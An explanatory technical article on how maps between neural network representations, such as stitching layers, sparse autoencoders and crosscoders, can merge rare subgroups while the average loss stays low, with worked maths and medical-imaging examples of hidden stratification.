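# How a low average loss can hide lost rare distinctions in maps between neural representations

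## What is a map between representations, and when has it lost a distinction?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and passes them to the next layer. The list, or vector, that a layer produces for one input is the network's *representation* of that input at that layer. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, stack these vectors into a table with one row per input and one column per artificial neuron. If two networks process the same inputs, the rows of their tables correspond, but the columns usually do not.

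A *learned map* is a function fitted to data that turns vectors of one representation into vectors of another, or into a list of features that people can read. Researchers use such maps to compare networks, translate words between languages and find out which concepts a language model's activations contain. They usually fit and judge a map by its average error, so a map can merge a rare category with a common one and still score well.

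A network might sort medical scans into "benign" and "abnormal". Most abnormal scans show common, mild conditions, but a few show a rare and dangerous subtype of disease that nobody has labelled. *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes how such a classifier could do well on average and still mislabel the rare disease as benign. The paper calls this uneven performance across unlabelled subgroups of a class *hidden stratification*.

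A *distinction* is a difference between two kinds of input that a representation records. If scans of the dangerous subtype and other abnormal scans produce vectors in different regions of the space, the representation records the distinction. The usual test is a *linear probe*, a classifier trained to compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. Its success depends on how one states the distinction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes an experiment on a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for "black stone or white stone" reached 62–75% accuracy. Probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers, so the poor result for colour did not mean that the activations lacked the state of the board.

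### Four kinds of learned map

A *stitching layer* joins two trained networks. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) calls one the sender and the other the receiver. The sender's early layers process the scan, the stitching layer transforms the resulting vector, and the receiver's late layers produce the label. Both networks stay frozen while the stitching layer is trained. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) writes the joined network as $h = g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}$, where $f_{\le i}$ is the first $i$ layers of the sender, $T$ is the stitching layer, and $g_{>j}$ is the layers of the receiver after layer $j$. $T$ is usually affine, a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, because a more powerful map could solve the task by itself.

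Maps between word embeddings are older. A word embedding gives each word a vector, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample et al., 2017) describes the original method, from 2013. The method takes 5,000 word pairs from a bilingual dictionary and finds the matrix $W$ that minimises $\sum_i \|W u_i - v_i\|^2$, where $u_i$ is the vector of a word and $v_i$ the vector of its translation. To translate another word, one multiplies its vector by $W$ and picks the target-language word whose vector is at the smallest angle to the result. Later versions require $W$ to be orthogonal, so it can only rotate and reflect the vectors.

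A *sparse autoencoder* maps a representation into a dictionary. Its encoder turns a vector $u$ into a list $z$ of entries called latents. The list is usually longer than the vector, and almost all of its entries are zero. The decoder rebuilds the vector from the few that remain. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the common form:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(u - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})), \qquad \hat{u} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

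TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, while ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Training minimises the squared error $\|\hat{u} - u\|^2$, averaged over the data. In practice, many latents each track a single concept. For the scan network, one latent might respond to fluid in the lungs and another, with luck, to the dangerous subtype.

A *crosscoder* applies the same idea to two models at once. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) encode the activations of both models into one shared list of latents. A separate decoder for each model then rebuilds that model's vector from the latents. The loss adds the squared errors of both reconstructions to a penalty on active latents. A latent with a long decoder vector for one model and a near-zero one for the other points to a concept that only one of them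 represents. Lindsey and colleagues used this to compare the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model from which Anthropic had finetuned it. Such comparisons are called *model diffing*, and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends them to any number of models, feature by feature.

All four maps come out of the same kind of calculation. A loss function assigns an error to each example, and training searches for the parameters with the lowest mean error over the dataset. For word maps, sparse autoencoders and crosscoders, the error is a distance between vectors. For a stitching layer it can be that distance or the error of the receiver's final output. Evaluation often puts the same mean in another form, *explained variance*, which Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, write as

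$$1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the target vectors}}.$$

A value of 0.95 means that the squared errors amount to 5% of the total variation. It leaves open which inputs they fall on.

### Average loss, subgroup loss and worst-group accuracy

Suppose the inputs fall into groups $g = 1, \dots, G$, and group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the data. The *subgroup loss* $L_g$ is the mean error over the inputs of that group alone. The *average loss* is

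$$L_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} p_g L_g, \qquad \sum_{g=1}^{G} p_g = 1.$$

The average loss weights each group by its frequency, so a subtype found in one scan in a thousand gets a thousandth of the weight. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) use this notation in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* for patients who have had different medical tests. They point out that a low average loss does not imply good performance on every group.

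The worst-group loss, $\max_g L_g$, is the highest loss of any group, regardless of the groups' shares. When answers are either right or wrong, the counterpart is *worst-group accuracy*, $\min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g$. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) computes it by evaluating accuracy on each group and taking the minimum. Worst-group accuracy can be far below average accuracy. One image classifier trained on photographs of birds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy.

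Worst-group accuracy depends on which groups are listed. If the only groups are "benign" and "abnormal", the average over the abnormal scans hides a complete failure on the dangerous subtype.

### What counts as a collapse

A map can have a high loss on a subgroup and still preserve the distinction between that subgroup and others. For example, it could shift every vector of the dangerous subtype by the same large amount. The squared error for that group would be high, but a probe could still easily separate the subtype from other abnormal scans. A map can also lose the distinction while adding little squared error, if the two kinds of scan were close together to begin with and the map puts them in the same place. The definition of collapse therefore has to refer to what someone can still read from the vectors.

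Call any function that takes a vector and returns a guess about the input a *reader*, and fix a class $\mathcal{V}$ of readers, for example all linear probes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a measure of what such a class can extract. Let $S$ record whether an abnormal scan shows the dangerous subtype. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(S \mid u)$ be the lowest average log loss (a penalty for confident wrong guesses) that any reader in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach when it predicts $S$ from the vector $u$. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(S \mid \varnothing)$ be the lowest it can reach without the vector. The usable information is the difference:

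$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(u \to S) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(S \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(S \mid u).$$

A map $T$ *collapses* the distinction $S$ for the readers $\mathcal{V}$ when $I_{\mathcal{V}}(u \to S)$ is clearly above zero and $I_{\mathcal{V}}(T(u) \to S)$ is zero or close to it. This means that the best reader in the class could tell the two kinds of scan apart before the map, but does little or no better than guessing afterward, even when retrained on the mapped vectors.

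Log loss is also an average, so this comparison needs a sample with equal numbers of both kinds of scan. There, the usable information about a binary distinction lies between 0 and 1 bit. If only one abnormal scan in a thousand showed the subtype, a perfect reader would gain about 0.011 bits, and a complete loss of the distinction could be mistaken for noise.

Whether a distinction is lost depends on the class of readers as well as the map. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the class never raises the lowest achievable loss, so a nonlinear network can still recover a distinction that linear probes cannot. They also show that processing can create usable information. For example, an encrypted message completely determines its plain text, but a language-processing program can do almost nothing with it until someone decrypts it.

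For linear probes and an affine map $T(u) = Wu + b$, the conditions for a collapse are easy to work out. A probe with weights $w$ on the mapped vectors computes

$$w \cdot (Wu + b) = (W^{\top}w) \cdot u + w \cdot b,$$

which is another linear probe on the original vectors. An affine map therefore cannot make anything newly readable for linear probes, and if $W$ is invertible it cannot hide anything from them either. It collapses the distinction only when none of the directions that separate the two kinds of scan survives multiplication by $W$. An orthogonal word map preserves all distances, as Conneau and colleagues note, so it cannot merge two words. It can still place a rare word next to the wrong translation. The nearest-neighbour lookup then fails on a word that a retrained probe would pick out.

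### Four situations that look alike from outside

Suppose a stitched network gives the same output for the dangerous subtype as for a mild abnormality. Four faults could cause this. Training new linear probes separately on the sender's vectors and on the mapped vectors narrows them down. To distinguish the faults that probes can't, one can enlarge the gap between the two kinds of scan in the mapped vectors and check whether the output changes.

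| What happened to the subtype | Probe on the sender's vectors | Probe on the mapped vectors | Output after enlarging the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender never recorded it | fails | fails | no gap to enlarge |
| The map merged it with other abnormal scans | succeeds | fails | no gap to enlarge |
| The map shrank the difference | succeeds | succeeds | changes |
| The map kept it, but the later layers do not use it | succeeds | succeeds | stays the same |

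No map can restore a subtype that the sender never recorded. For stitching, Almudévar and Ortega use the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, to show that a deterministic stitching layer cannot add information that the sender's vectors lack. Whether a network trained on coarse labels records finer categories varies with its design. Sohoni and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with only the labels "below five" and "five or above". The features of a convolutional network formed well-separated clusters for the individual digits, but those of a fully connected network did not. Sohoni and colleagues compared the clusters in a plot, so a probe might still have found the digits in the fully connected network.

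Sometimes the inputs lack the information needed to make a distinction. Konti and colleagues prove that, for the same population, recording additional tests can lower the best achievable loss but never raise it, provided that the model can ignore them. They therefore judge a model by its *excess loss*, $L_g - L_g^{\star}$, where $L_g^{\star}$ is the lowest loss that the model class can reach on group $g$. If the dangerous subtype is detectable only by a blood test, a high loss on those scans is not evidence against the map.

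Merging categories is collapse in the sense defined above, and a sparse autoencoder can do it in ways that an affine map cannot. Its dictionary may contain no latent for the subtype, or the latent may be too weak to rank among the $K$ largest. The decoder may then reconstruct the scan as an ordinary abnormal one. Peng and colleagues argue that a reconstruction always encodes strictly less about the input than the original vector does. Their claim is about total information, so finding out which distinctions were lost requires a probe for each one.

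If a map shrinks a difference without removing it, whether the distinction is lost depends on what reads the map's output. Suppose a map reduces the gap between the subtype and the other abnormal scans to a hundredth of its size and leaves all other directions unchanged. This map is linear and invertible, so a linear layer placed directly after it could undo it, an argument that Klabunde and colleagues report from earlier work. A retrained probe can also compensate by multiplying the relevant weights by a hundred. The receiver's frozen layers cannot adjust, and the remaining gap may be too small to change their output. In that case, the distinction has collapsed for the frozen layers but survived for linear probes. Noise, rounding or a penalty on large weights can prevent a probe from recovering it too.

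The later layers may also not use a distinction, even when it reaches them at full size. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probing studies have catalogued a wealth of information in network activations, but they urge care about what its presence proves. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a case in image models that count objects. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, but those vectors had no causal influence on the model's answer. In the middle layers, the vectors at those positions did influence the answer, although probes could read the count from them only weakly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result. Switching off features that mattered to both a probe and the model changed the model's output far more than switching off the same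 number of features that mattered only to the probe.

If a probe can detect the subtype in the mapped vectors, the map has not merged it with other cases, but the receiver's output may still not depend on it. Testing the receiver on its own vectors for the same scans helps to find out why. If its output responds to the subtype there, the later layers can use the distinction, and the problem is the size or position that the map gives it. If the output does not respond even there, a better map will not help, and the later layers need retraining.

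## How can the average stay low while a category disappears?

A map that loses the dangerous subtype can still score well because the average multiplies the subtype's loss by its frequency. There is a simple limit to how much this can hide. Squared errors, log losses and error rates are never negative, so no term in $L_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g p_g L_g$ can be larger than the whole sum:

$$p_g L_g \le L_{\text{avg}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L_g \le \frac{L_{\text{avg}}}{p_g}.$$

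The loss on a group that makes up half of the data is at most twice the average, but the loss on a group that makes up one input in a thousand can be a thousand times the average. The average error rate therefore has to fall below 0.1% before it rules out errors on every input in the smaller group.

Compare two maps for the scan network. Map A leads to a wrong output for 2% of the scans in every group. Map B leads to a wrong output for 1% of the common scans and for every scan of the dangerous subtype, which makes up 0.1% of the data. The average error of map A is 2%. That of map B is

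$$0.999 \times 1\% + 0.001 \times 100\% = 1.099\%.$$

Anyone who chooses by the average will choose B, even if missing a case of the subtype does far more harm than any other mistake. To guarantee from the average alone that a map errs on at most 5% of the subtype, the average error must be at most $0.05 \times 0.001$, or 0.005%, which is five errors in 100,000 scans.

Random variation in the test data makes the failure even harder to notice. A test set of 10,000 scans contains about ten of the subtype, and failing on all ten raises the measured error by 0.1 percentage points. If a map's true error rate is 1%, its measured rate typically varies by about 0.1 percentage points between test sets of this size.

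### The cost of merging two groups

For maps that rebuild vectors, the cost of a merger follows from the size of the gap between the groups. Suppose that every common scan has the vector $m$ and every scan of the subtype has the vector $m + \delta$, and let $p$ be the subtype's frequency. A map that merges the two must output one vector for both. The average squared error is lowest if that vector is the overall mean, $m + p\delta$. The squared error is then $p^2\|\delta\|^2$ on each common scan and $(1-p)^2\|\delta\|^2$ on each scan of the subtype. Weighted by frequency, the errors add up to

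$$(1-p)\,p^2\|\delta\|^2 + p\,(1-p)^2\|\delta\|^2 = p(1-p)\|\delta\|^2.$$

With $p = 0.001$, $\|\delta\|^2 = 10$ and a total variance of 100, the merger adds 0.00999 to the mean squared error, or about 0.01% of the variance. An explained variance of 95.00% would drop to 94.99%. Almost all of this error comes from the subtype, whose scans each have a squared error of 9.98. If the two groups were equally common, the same gap would account for 2.5% of the variance, 250 times as much.

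The increase in average log loss is just as small, at the 0.011 bits per scan that a perfect reader would have gained. A reader with no information about the subtype does best by giving it a probability of 0.001 on every scan. Its log loss is then about 10 bits on each scan of the subtype but only 0.0014 bits on each of the others.

These small costs explain why an evaluation can miss the loss of a distinction. They don't yet explain why training would cause it. Keeping the subtype separate lowers the average loss, if only slightly, so a map that could keep every distinction at no cost would keep this one too. An online notebook, *Learning Statistical Models Which Predict Well Across Many Rare Categories* (2023), points out where the frequencies start to matter. If a single setting of the parameters minimises the loss of every group, that setting is best whatever the frequencies. If the groups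 need different settings, the minimum of the average is a compromise weighted towards the larger groups. With two groups, minimising the average is equivalent to minimising

$$L_{\text{common}} + \frac{p}{1-p}\,L_{\text{rare}}.$$

The loss of the rare group acts as a penalty term, and for $p = 0.001$ its weight is 1/999.

Sohoni and colleagues illustrate such a compromise with a drawing of two classes, each made up of a common and a rare subclass. A classifier has to separate the classes with one straight line. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights produces a diagonal line that puts both rare subclasses on the wrong side and still has a low average loss. A horizontal line would minimize the worst-group loss.

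A learned map trades accuracy on one group for accuracy on another when it has too little capacity, when large weights are penalized, or when training ends too soon. In each case, the distinctions that contribute least to the average loss disappear first.

### Too little capacity

Some maps reduce each vector to a small number of dimensions, $r$, before producing their output. If such a map has to reproduce its input, its error is lowest when it keeps the $r$ directions along which the data vary most. A gap $\delta$ between the means of two groups contributes a variance of $p(1-p)\|\delta\|^2$ along its own direction, where $p$ is the fraction of the data in one of the groups. This is $0.25\,\|\delta\|^2$ for two equally common groups and $0.000999\,\|\delta\|^2$ for a subtype with $p = 0.001$. The rare subtype's gap must therefore be $\sqrt{0.25/0.000999} \approx 16$ times as long as a balanced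 gap to contribute the same variance.

This comparison assumes that nothing else varies along the direction of the gap. Other variation there would make the map more likely to keep that direction. The gap may also lie partly along a direction that the map keeps for other reasons, so a probe may still find the subtype.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed training in this situation for linear networks with one hidden layer. They assumed whitened inputs, which have the same variance in every direction. The relation between inputs and outputs can then be separated into *modes*, each of which links one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. If the hidden layer has room for only $r$ modes, training can stall at many combinations of them, but only the combination of the $r$ strongest is stable, so more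 training does not recover the weaker modes.

In a sparse autoencoder, the scarce resource is the latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat its training as a problem of allocation. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular directions. If feature $i$ is present in a share $p_i$ of the data and gets $n_i$ latents, the average loss is

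$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

If each feature is either absent or present at one fixed size, one latent is enough to rebuild it, and that latent lowers the average loss in proportion to $p_i$. The best use of $N$ latents is therefore to cover the $N$ most frequent features and leave out the rest. Michaud and colleagues note that this agrees with the rough order in which real dictionaries acquire concepts.

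Adding latents does not always extend a dictionary to rarer features. Some features vary continuously, like a position on a circle, and a sparse autoencoder can keep lowering its loss by adding latents that each cover a smaller arc. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single common feature of this kind took up most of the dictionary, and 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. They could not establish whether this happens in real networks. When they trained autoencoders on shapes whose points also varied in their distance from the origin, extra latents soon stopped lowering the loss, so real features of that shape would leave more latents for rarer features.

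The faster feature frequencies fall with rank, the less the omitted rare features add to the average loss. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained a small model to compress many features into a few dimensions and reconstruct them. In one regime, the model represented only the most frequent features, and its loss was proportional to the summed frequencies of the features it ignored. Suppose there are 1,000 features and room for 100. If frequency is inversely proportional to the square of rank, ignoring the other 900 leaves only 0.5% of the loss of a model that represents nothing. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank, as is roughly true of words (Zipf's law), it leaves 31%. The combined loss from those 900 features is then hard to overlook, but the 500th feature alone accounts for less than 0.03%.

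A model with fewer dimensions than features can still represent all of them. In the other regime that Liu and colleagues studied, called strong superposition, the model did this by using overlapping directions, and the error came mostly from interference between features. Changing how strongly the optimiser penalised large weights moved the model between the two regimes, and a stronger penalty led it to ignore rare features. Liu and colleagues found that four families of open language models were in the strong regime. In such models, rare features are more likely to be blurred by interference than absent, although a sparse autoencoder trained on the models' activations may still have no latent for those features.

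An affine stitching layer between two networks of equal width has no such bottleneck. If it loses a distinction, the more likely cause is a penalty on its weights or how its training went.

### Penalties on large weights

Training often adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the average loss, to limit overfitting. For linear maps this is called a ridge penalty, and its strength is written $\lambda$. Consider a map that should reproduce its input, and look at one direction along which the data have variance $v$. If the map multiplies that direction by $w$, the loss is

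$$v(1-w)^2 + \lambda w^2, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad w = \frac{v}{v+\lambda}.$$

Only the error term grows with the variance, so the penalty shrinks low-variance gaps more. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\|\delta\|^2 = 10$, a balanced gap has variance $v = 2.5$ and keeps 99.6% of its length. The rare gap has $v = 0.00999$ and shrinks to about half its length. Retraining a linear probe can undo this shrinkage, but a receiver's frozen layers cannot adjust to it.

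With two layers in a row, the same penalty can remove the gap completely. Let the map multiply the direction by $a$ and then by $b$, so that $w = ab$, and let the penalty be $\lambda(a^2 + b^2)$. The cheapest way to reach a given $w$ is to set $a = b = \sqrt{w}$, which costs $2\lambda w$. The loss becomes

$$v(1-w)^2 + 2\lambda w, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad w = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda}{v}\right).$$

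The balanced gap again keeps 99.6% of its length. For the rare gap, $v$ is slightly smaller than $\lambda$, so the best value of $w$ is exactly zero. No probe, linear or nonlinear, can then recover the distinction from that direction.

Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, prove that a threshold of this kind exists for classifiers. They treat the input vectors to a stack of linear layers as free parameters and penalise the size of both these vectors and the weights. When all classes are the same size, all the weights are zero at the optimum once the penalties pass a certain level. When classes differ in size and there is no bias term, the lengths of the learned vectors depend on how many examples each class has.

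Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, found that rare classes can also merge with one another. The last layer of a classifier holds one weight vector for each class and scores the class by multiplying that vector with the representation of the input. Fang and colleagues studied a simplified model with a limit on the average size of the weights and representations. As they increased the ratio between the sizes of the common and the rare classes, the angles between the rare classes' weight vectors shrank. They found numerically that the vectors become identical at a finite ratio, and proved that they merge as the ratio goes to infinity. Once the vectors are identical, the classifier gives all the rare classes the same probability for every input. Fang and colleagues call this *minority collapse*.

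Fang and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way by training two types of image classifier, VGG and ResNet, on two standard datasets with ten classes each. They cut some of the classes down to a fraction of their images and used an ordinary weight penalty. The rare classes' weight vectors merged once the ratio of images in each common class to images in each rare class was large enough. In another experiment, they kept each rare class at five or six training images and increased only the number of common images. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, test accuracy on the rare classes fell.

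This failure would barely change the average. Suppose a training set has seven classes of 5,000 images each and three classes of 5 images each. A network that classifies every common image correctly, but guesses among the three rare classes for each rare image, misclassifies about 0.03% of the training images.

### Slow learning

Even if the best possible map keeps the subtype, training may stop before reaching it. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient of the average loss, and in that gradient each group's contribution carries the factor $p_g$. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, show the effect in a deliberately simple case, where each class $k$ has its own parameter and its own squared loss. After $t$ steps of size $\alpha$, the share of the initial error that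 remains is

$$(1 - \alpha \pi_k)^t,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the frequency of the class. A larger step would speed up the rare classes, but a step much larger than $1/\pi_1$, where $\pi_1$ is the frequency of the most common class, makes training unstable.

With two classes of frequency 0.999 and 0.001 and a step size of 1, a single step removes 99.9% of the common class's error. The average loss also falls by 99.9%, and its curve is almost flat from then on. But 37% of the rare class's error remains after 1,000 steps, and reducing it to 5% takes about 3,000.

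Kunstner and colleagues observed the same pattern in larger models. They trained a small GPT-2 language model on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens (words or pieces of words) by frequency. Stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rare ones. They also took a dataset of handwritten digits with ten classes of about 5,000 images each and added roughly 10,000 new classes of five images each, made by copying digits and adding a barcode in the corner. Gradient descent learned the original classes but made almost no progress on the new ones. Because the new classes made up half of the data, the average loss visibly stalled. They point out that slow progress on a single class with 1% of the data need not have much effect on the average.

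The choice of optimiser makes a large difference. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient, which largely cancels the frequency factor. In both experiments it made progress on rare and common classes alike. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analysed a linear model that predicts the next word from the current one. To reach a small error under Zipf's law, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size, while the number for sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, grows with the square root of vocabulary size.

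Their results for other distributions show how an average can mislead. If word frequencies fall with the square of the rank, the number of steps that gradient descent needs to reach a given relative loss does not depend on the size of the vocabulary. Adding 100,000 rarer words to such a vocabulary would leave the training curve almost unchanged, because those words contribute so little to the loss that gradient descent can reach the target without learning them.

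Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rarer a latent is, the smaller the gradient for its decoder vector, in direct proportion to how often the latent is active. With the latents' activations held fixed, the slowest direction in the decoder takes at least R times as long to learn as the fastest, where R is the frequency of the most common latent divided by that of the rarest. If the most common latent is active on one input in ten and the rarest on one in 100,000, R is 10,000. Vafaii and colleagues calculate that Adam reduces the disparity without removing it. For 16,384 latents whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, the lower bound on the slowdown is a factor of 16,384 for plain gradient descent and 128 for a simplified form of Adam. They propose an update rule that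 divides out the frequency.

### The order of learning in deeper networks

Frequency does not always slow a linear map down. With whitened inputs, a map that consists of a single matrix learns all its modes at about the same time. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, show that a second layer changes this, even without a nonlinearity. If the weights start out small, the time to learn a mode of strength $s$ is about

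$$\frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon} \quad \text{with two layers}, \qquad \tau\,\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon} \quad \text{with one},$$

where $\tau$ depends on the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is the small initial strength of the mode in the network. The difference arises because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the weights of the other layer. While both are small, neither changes much.

With whitened inputs, the strength of the mode for a gap between two groups is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\|\delta\|$. In the running example this is 0.1 for the rare gap and 1.58 for the balanced one, so the two-layer network takes about 16 times longer to learn the rare distinction, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The learning curve is S-shaped, so the network represents almost none of the distinction for most of that time and then learns it quickly. If training ends on the initial plateau, the two groups are still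 merged, or nearly so, in the resulting map.

Saxe and colleagues work through an example with four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The network learns to separate animals from plants before it separates birds from fish, because the broader distinction explains more of the items' properties. Before it learns the second distinction, it treats the salmon partly as a generic animal, and its estimate of whether a salmon can fly rises before falling again. The error on this property grows while the total error shrinks. A single-layer map never shows this rise.

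The formulas hold for linear networks. In their 2013 paper, Saxe and colleagues simulated a nonlinear network that learned a similar hierarchy, and its learning curves were close to those given by the formulas. They caution that the match probably depends on the problem.

### Gradient starvation

When training uses labels instead of target vectors, a network can also fail to learn a distinction because it can predict the labels without it. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The gradient for an example nearly vanishes once that probability is close to 1. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes how a network that learns one useful feature quickly soon classifies most examples correctly, after which those examples provide almost no gradient for learning other features.

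Suppose that nearly all abnormal scans, including those of the dangerous subtype, contain a bright patch. A stitching layer trained on the labels "benign" and "abnormal" can succeed by passing on the patch. The subtype's scans then get the right label, so they provide almost no training signal for passing on the finer signs that set them apart. If the layer is instead trained to match the receiver's vectors, the squared error on those scans stays high until the layer reproduces the gap between them and other abnormal scans.

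The paper demonstrates the effect with points in a plane that belong to two classes. In one version of the data, no straight line separates the classes, and a small network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly so that the horizontal coordinate alone separates the classes, by a very narrow margin, the network ignores the vertical coordinate. Neither switching to Adam nor using several standard forms of regularisation changed this.

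According to a theorem in the same paper, when two features of unequal strength occur together in some examples, strengthening the stronger one weakens the trained network's response to the other. The proof covers two-class classification in a regime where a very wide network behaves like a linear model. A feature's strength here depends on the whole training set, so a feature that appears in few examples tends to be weak. Starvation can also be useful, since ignoring the weaker features can prevent overfitting if new data contain the same dominant feature.

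### When rarity does no harm

Rarity alone does not make a map lose a distinction. If the target vectors are an exact affine function of the source vectors, one matrix and one constant vector give zero error on every group. A map with enough capacity and no penalty will then preserve a subtype, however rare, if training reaches the minimum loss and the data contain enough examples to determine the map in the subtype's direction.

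A large gap can make up for a low frequency. With $p = 0.001$ and $\|\delta\|^2 = 2{,}500$, the subtype contributes as much variance as the balanced gap in the earlier example, and the gap keeps 99.6% of its length under a ridge penalty of 0.01.

Saxe and colleagues derive a related threshold for categories hidden in noisy data. They consider $N_o$ objects with $N_f$ possible properties, and a category of $K_o$ objects that tend to share $K_f$ of them. A linear network with two layers can learn the category only if its *coherence*,

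$$C = \text{SNR} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}},$$

exceeds 1. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more often the shared properties occur inside the category than outside it. With 1,000 objects, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 objects that share 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category of only 10 objects would need at least 127 shared properties.

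The geometry of the inputs also affects how quickly a network learns rare classes. Kunstner and colleagues note that plain gradient descent fits rare and common classes equally fast when all the examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, because the network then learns each example independently.

More training helps when slow learning is the only obstacle. In the two-class example above, 3,000 steps were enough to learn the rare class. Longer training does not widen a hidden layer or remove a penalty, and in the experiment with points in a plane, it still left the vertical coordinate unused.

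## What have studies of hidden subgroups in classifiers found?

Most measurements of how far a subgroup's performance can fall below the average come from classifiers. Classifiers output labels, so their errors are easier to count than those of a map between representations, but they too are usually trained to minimise an average loss. The term "hidden stratification" comes from medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined three X-ray classifiers on subgroups that had no training labels of their own.

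### Three X-ray classifiers

A network trained on pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a network gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures in the test data by location and appearance. The network's sensitivity, the share of fractures it caught, was 0.981 overall, but 0.911 for cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 0.900 for subtle ones. By these figures, the network missed about twelve fractures, about seven of them cervical, although only one fracture in eight was cervical.

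The second dataset, MURA, contains X-rays of limbs labeled "normal" or "abnormal". Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on 13,942 cases and tested it on 714. The AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for limbs containing metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease.

The third classifier looked for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, in line with published results, but it was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one.

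| Condition and measure | Subgroup | Share of cases | Subgroup score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture, sensitivity | Cervical | 13% | 0.911 | 0.981 |
| | Subtle | 6% | 0.900 | 0.981 |
| | Subtrochanteric (below the hip joint) | 5% | 0.957 | 0.981 |
| Limb abnormality, AUC | Metal hardware | 11% | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| | Degenerative disease | 43% | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Collapsed lung, AUC | With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 0.87 |
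| | Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 0.87 |

The result for collapsed lungs matters most to patients, because the classifier did worse on those without a chest drain, who need the diagnosis most. A chest drain is a tube that lets trapped air out of the chest, so a patient who has one is already being treated and is usually out of danger. An untreated collapsed lung can kill. The classifier's alarms were also correct only 60% of the time without a drain, compared with 90% with one. A hospital or regulator that saw only the overall AUC could approve the classifier for detecting untreated collapsed lungs, even though it does this poorly.

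### How the researchers found the subgroups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a different method for each kind of problem. For the hip and limb X-rays they used *schema completion*, in which an expert lists the subgroups that matter and labels them in the test data. This gives exact figures for each subgroup without requiring subgroup labels for the much larger training set. It can't reveal a subgroup the expert did not think of, and new treatments or diseases can make the list obsolete.

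A radiologist discovered the chest drain problem by *error auditing*, which means looking through the network's mistakes for patterns. The radiologist noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain, and then labelled the drains in the whole test set. An audit does not require a list of subgroups in advance, but someone has to recognise the pattern. If a subgroup has only three cases in the test data, the auditor may not notice a pattern even if the network gets all three wrong.

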